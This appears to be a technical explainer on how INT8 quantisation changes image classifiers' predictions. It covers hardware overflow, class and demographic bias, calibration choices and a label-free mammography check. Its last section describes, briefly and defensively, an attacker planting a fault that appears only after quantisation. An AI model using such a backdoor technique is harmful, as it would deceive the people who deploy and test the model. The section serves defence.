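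When Shin rounded every scale in the ResNet-50 file to a power of two, the Raspberry Pi and the Core i9 agreed less often. Agreement fell from 958 images to 919 when each scale was rounded to the nearest power of two, and to 869 when each was rounded up. Powers of two are far apart, so the new steps were often much coarser. The average difference between the two processors' logits grew by a factor of 2.35 with rounding to the nearest power and 4.34 with rounding up. The test covered one network and one pair of processors, and Shin did not inspect the kernels' code.

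### Older x86 processors can clip the sum

On some older x86 processors, even the sum of the INT8 products can be wrong. Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations* explains that chips with the AVX2 or AVX-512 instruction sets, but without the later dot-product instruction, add products in pairs and store each pair's sum as a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. If two activations are 255 and their weights are both 127, the sum should be 64,770, but the processor stores 32,767. The newer instruction adds four products directly into a 32-bit integer, which avoids the problem.

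The error can be worse when both inputs are signed. The software adds 128 to one input to make it unsigned, then subtracts the effect of the 128. If two activations and two weights are all 127, the two activation-weight products should sum to 32,258, but the result after clipping and subtraction is 255.

Intel's library avoids this in convolutions by halving the weights, which makes them slightly less precise. Its fully connected layers have no such protection, so the user has to choose ranges that can't overflow. According to ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models*, clipping is usually harmless but can cause a large accuracy drop. It suggests storing the weights in 7 bits, or using unsigned integers for both weights and activations. It also advises 7-bit weights for any model with per-channel scales on these processors, probably because such scales stretch every filter to the full integer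 range and so make large products more common.

According to OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, saturation is typical of efficient networks with activation functions other than ReLU. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are such networks, and they also lose accuracy in INT8 for other reasons. If one of them is much less accurate on an old server than on a newer one with the same model file, quantising it with 7-bit weights is a quick way to test for saturation.

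The Core i9 in Shin's experiment lacks the newer instruction, so clipping may have caused some of its disagreements with the ARM processors. Clipping can't explain the disagreements between the Cortex-A53 and the Raspberry Pi, or between the Jetson's GPU and CPU, because none of these is an x86 processor.

### Which classes and people lose accuracy

A loss of 0.2 points could fall evenly on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or mostly on a few. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested this by training 30 copies of ResNet-50 for each method of compression. For every class, they compared the accuracy of the compressed and original networks, after subtracting the change in overall accuracy, and counted the classes with a statistically significant difference. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction among the 30 networks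 changed. The comparison includes pruning, which removes weights by setting them to zero:

| Version | Top-1 (%) | Classes affected | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68 | – | – |
| FP16 | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8, fixed activation ranges | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |
| INT8, dynamic activation ranges | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
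| 90% of the weights removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

With 1,000 classes and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone. The number for FP16 is close to that, while the number for INT8 with fixed ranges is about 70 higher. Rounding to INT8 therefore seems to affect some classes more than others, but far fewer than heavy pruning does.

The image counts are harder to interpret. FP16 conversion normally changes very few of ResNet-50's predictions, but here it appears to change 2,019 out of 50,000. This is probably because each method had its own 30 trained networks, so the count includes ordinary differences between training runs. The INT8 count is only 74 images higher than the FP16 count.

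Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, including some whose predictions had changed after pruning. These images were more likely than the others to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%), to show several objects (59% against 40%), and to need a fine distinction between similar classes (44% against 9%). Unpruned networks were also less accurate on such images, at about 40% compared with 77% overall. Pruning, like small rounding errors, mainly changed predictions that were already doubtful.

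Hard images can be more common among photographs of some groups of people than others. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The share of non-blond men wrongly classified as blond rose by half, from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the same error rate rose by only 6% among women. Among older men, the error rate doubled from 1.12% to about 2.3%.

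Those figures for men and women come from pruned networks, so they do not estimate the harm from INT8. INT8 lowered accuracy by 0.08 points, to 94.65%, and changed the most common prediction for 414 images, about 2% of the test set. On those images, the INT8 networks were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies bias at every level they tested, but they give a detailed breakdown by age and gender only for pruning. Later work has also concentrated on pruning. Iofinova (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, describes compression as a relatively little-studied source of bias.

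*Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* provides the best available figures on how INT8 affects individual classes, from 50 conversions of MobileNetV2 with different calibration images. With 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), average accuracy was 72.0% with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, while the standard deviations for the ten classes listed ranged from 0 to 1.44 points. Each class has 50 validation images, so a single image changes its accuracy by 2 points, more than the largest of these deviations. At 6 bits, one class fell from 94.0% to 85.6%, or about four images, while the average fell by 1.8 points.

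A method that raises average accuracy can also lower accuracy for some classes. At 6 bits, replacing a simple search for the scales with AdaRound raised average accuracy from 70.2% to 72.0%, but one class fell from 70.6% to 67.2% while another rose from 74.3% to 81.9%. Choosing a repair by average accuracy alone could therefore make an important class worse.

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, which is too few to check one class. If 4% of answers change between right and wrong, that is two images, and the standard error of the class's accuracy gap is about 2.8 percentage points. With 500 images it is about 0.9. An engineer who cares about one class, such as poisonous mushrooms, should collect several hundred photographs of it and run the paired comparison on those alone. The same applies to groups of people if the application classifies faces or medical images.

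### Calibration images and corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* also tests calibration sets that don't resemble the test images. Replacing some of the calibration images with random noise lowered average accuracy and affected some classes much more. Taking half of the calibration images from one class barely changed the average but changed the accuracy of several classes. It didn't reliably improve the class that supplied the extra images, so adding photographs of an important class to the calibration set is not a dependable way to protect its accuracy.

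Those tests changed the calibration images and kept the ordinary test images. In use, it is more common to calibrate with good photographs and then get worse images when the camera gets dirty, the light fades or the lens loses focus. Hooker and colleagues tested such conditions with ImageNet-C, which applies 16 kinds of artificial damage such as blur, noise and fog to the validation images, and with ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Pruned networks lost more accuracy on both than unpruned ones, and the difference grew with heavier pruning. The tests did not include INT8 networks, which differed much less from the originals on ordinary images, so these results may overstate the effect of quantisation.

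Corrupted images could still widen the INT8 accuracy gap in two ways. They usually reduce the network's confidence, so more images have a small logit margin and a rounding error of the same size changes more predictions. They can also produce activations outside the calibrated range, which the chip clips. The input layer avoids this if its range covers every possible pixel value, but activations in later layers have no such fixed limits.

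Including damaged photographs in the calibration set would reduce clipping, but the wider ranges would make rounding coarser for ordinary images. The simplest way to decide is to copy the validation images, apply the kinds of damage likely in the camera's images, and measure the accuracy gap between FP32 and INT8 for each kind. If both lose the same amount of accuracy, the problem lies in the original training, and changing the quantisation won't help. If INT8 loses more, the engineer can try a wider range or a percentile rule that clips fewer values.

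### A mammography test without labels

Medical images show how poorly an ImageNet gap can predict the gap on another task. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, fine-tuned four networks to classify breast abnormalities in X-rays as malignant or benign. They converted each to INT8 with PyTorch and 500 calibration images, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds:

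| Network | FP32 accuracy (%) | INT8 accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | FP32 F1 (%) | INT8 F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 6.4 | 61.3 | 23.7 |
| VGG-16 | 72.4 | 70.3 | 2.1 | 65.7 | 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 51.5 |

F1 combines the share of malignant cases that the network finds with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct. ViT-B/16's F1 fell from 61.3% to 23.7%, which implies that the INT8 version found well under half as many malignant cases as the FP32 version, although its accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. The result varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Wide ResNet-50 lost 1.0 point of accuracy but 13.6 points of F1. Missed cancers matter more than overall accuracy in a screening tool, so an engineer should measure them separately.

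The samples are small. The paper describes both a test set of 704 images and a subset of 384, and the reported accuracies match the subset. If a tenth of 384 answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the accuracy gap would be about 1.6 points. The losses of more than 6 points are therefore probably real, while those of VGG-16 and Wide ResNet-50 could be due to chance. Using three seeds reduces the randomness from training, but all the runs use the same images.

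ResNet-50 lost only a few tenths of a point on ImageNet in most tests, so a loss of 6.5 points is surprisingly large. The difficulty of the task may explain it. With two classes and an accuracy of 73%, many images are probably near ties, and rounding can easily change their predicted class. Kotla and Gomez did not quantise the weights and activations separately, so a poor activation range or unequal weight scales could also be responsible.

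Hospitals often lack expert labels for their own images, so Kotla and Gomez propose a check that needs none. They run each image through both versions and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of probabilities:

similarity = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² × √Σ qᵢ²)

where p holds the FP32 probabilities and q the INT8 ones. Identical lists give 1. If FP32 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and INT8 gives 0.4 and 0.6, the similarity is 0.64. The check flags any image with a similarity below 0.8. These are the results over the three seeds combined, with 1,152 predictions per network:

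| Network | Flagged | INT8 accuracy, flagged (%) | INT8 accuracy, others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 123 | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 114 | 26.3 | 69.6 |
| VGG-16 | 56 | 28.6 | 72.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 211 | 44.5 | 73.9 |

INT8 did much worse on the flagged images for all four networks, but some seeds had very few such images. For both VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, one seed had only four.

On nearly all the flagged images, the two versions chose different classes. With two classes, exactly one version is right when they disagree, so their accuracies on such images add up to 100%. On ViT-B/16's flagged images, FP32 scored 74.5% and INT8 25.5%, averaged over seeds. However, the check can miss a changed prediction when the two classes are nearly tied. For example, if FP32 gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and INT8 gives 0.45 and 0.55, the predicted class changes but the similarity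 is 0.98.

The number of flagged images measures how much the network has changed, not how much accuracy it has lost. Wide ResNet-50 had the most flagged images, 18% of the total, and the smallest accuracy gap. The FP32 version was right on only about 52% of those images, so the INT8 version corrected nearly as many errors as it introduced. An engineer without labels can use a high count as a reason to investigate, but not as an estimate of the accuracy loss.

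Kotla and Gomez compared the check with a simpler one that uses only the INT8 network's confidence. For ResNet-50, the quarter of images with the lowest similarity was 30.3 points less accurate than the rest, while the quarter with the lowest confidence was 17.4 points less accurate. The advantage was similar for ViT-B/16 and Wide ResNet-50 but only 1.8 points for VGG-16. The similarity check uses more information because it also runs the FP32 network. A device that can run the FP32 network on every image hardly needs the INT8 version, so the check suits testing before deployment, when the engineer can run both versions on unlabelled images from where the device will be used.

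The 0.8 threshold comes from a two-class task and may not suit a classifier with 1,000 classes. A simple alternative for such a classifier is to list the images whose predicted class changed and sort them by FP32 logit margin. Changes are normal when the margin is small, but a change despite a large margin suggests a fault such as a clipped range or ignored scales, so the engineer can look at those images first.

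### Faults that someone has planted

An attacker can train a network so that it behaves normally in FP32 and misbehaves only after quantisation. Slightly different FP32 weights can round to the same INT8 weight, so the attacker can make some changes to the FP32 network's behaviour without changing the INT8 network. The quantised network could lose accuracy in general or give wrong answers for one chosen class or pattern.

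Testing only the downloaded FP32 file would not reveal a fault that appears only after conversion to INT8. The tests therefore need to include the deployed INT8 model, made with the same converter and settings. The ordinary accuracy comparison would show an overall loss, but it might not reveal a fault triggered by one pattern, because the validation images probably don't contain that pattern. Testing individual classes and unusual photographs improves the chance of finding such a fault but doesn't guarantee it.

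Converting the network with a different tool or different scales may remove such a fault, but an engineer can't rely on that. It is safer to start from weights whose publisher and training history are known, and to check that the downloaded file matches the publisher's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A checksum can't reveal a fault that the publisher planted, so a classifier used for safety or medical decisions needs the INT8 tests even when its weights come from a trusted source.
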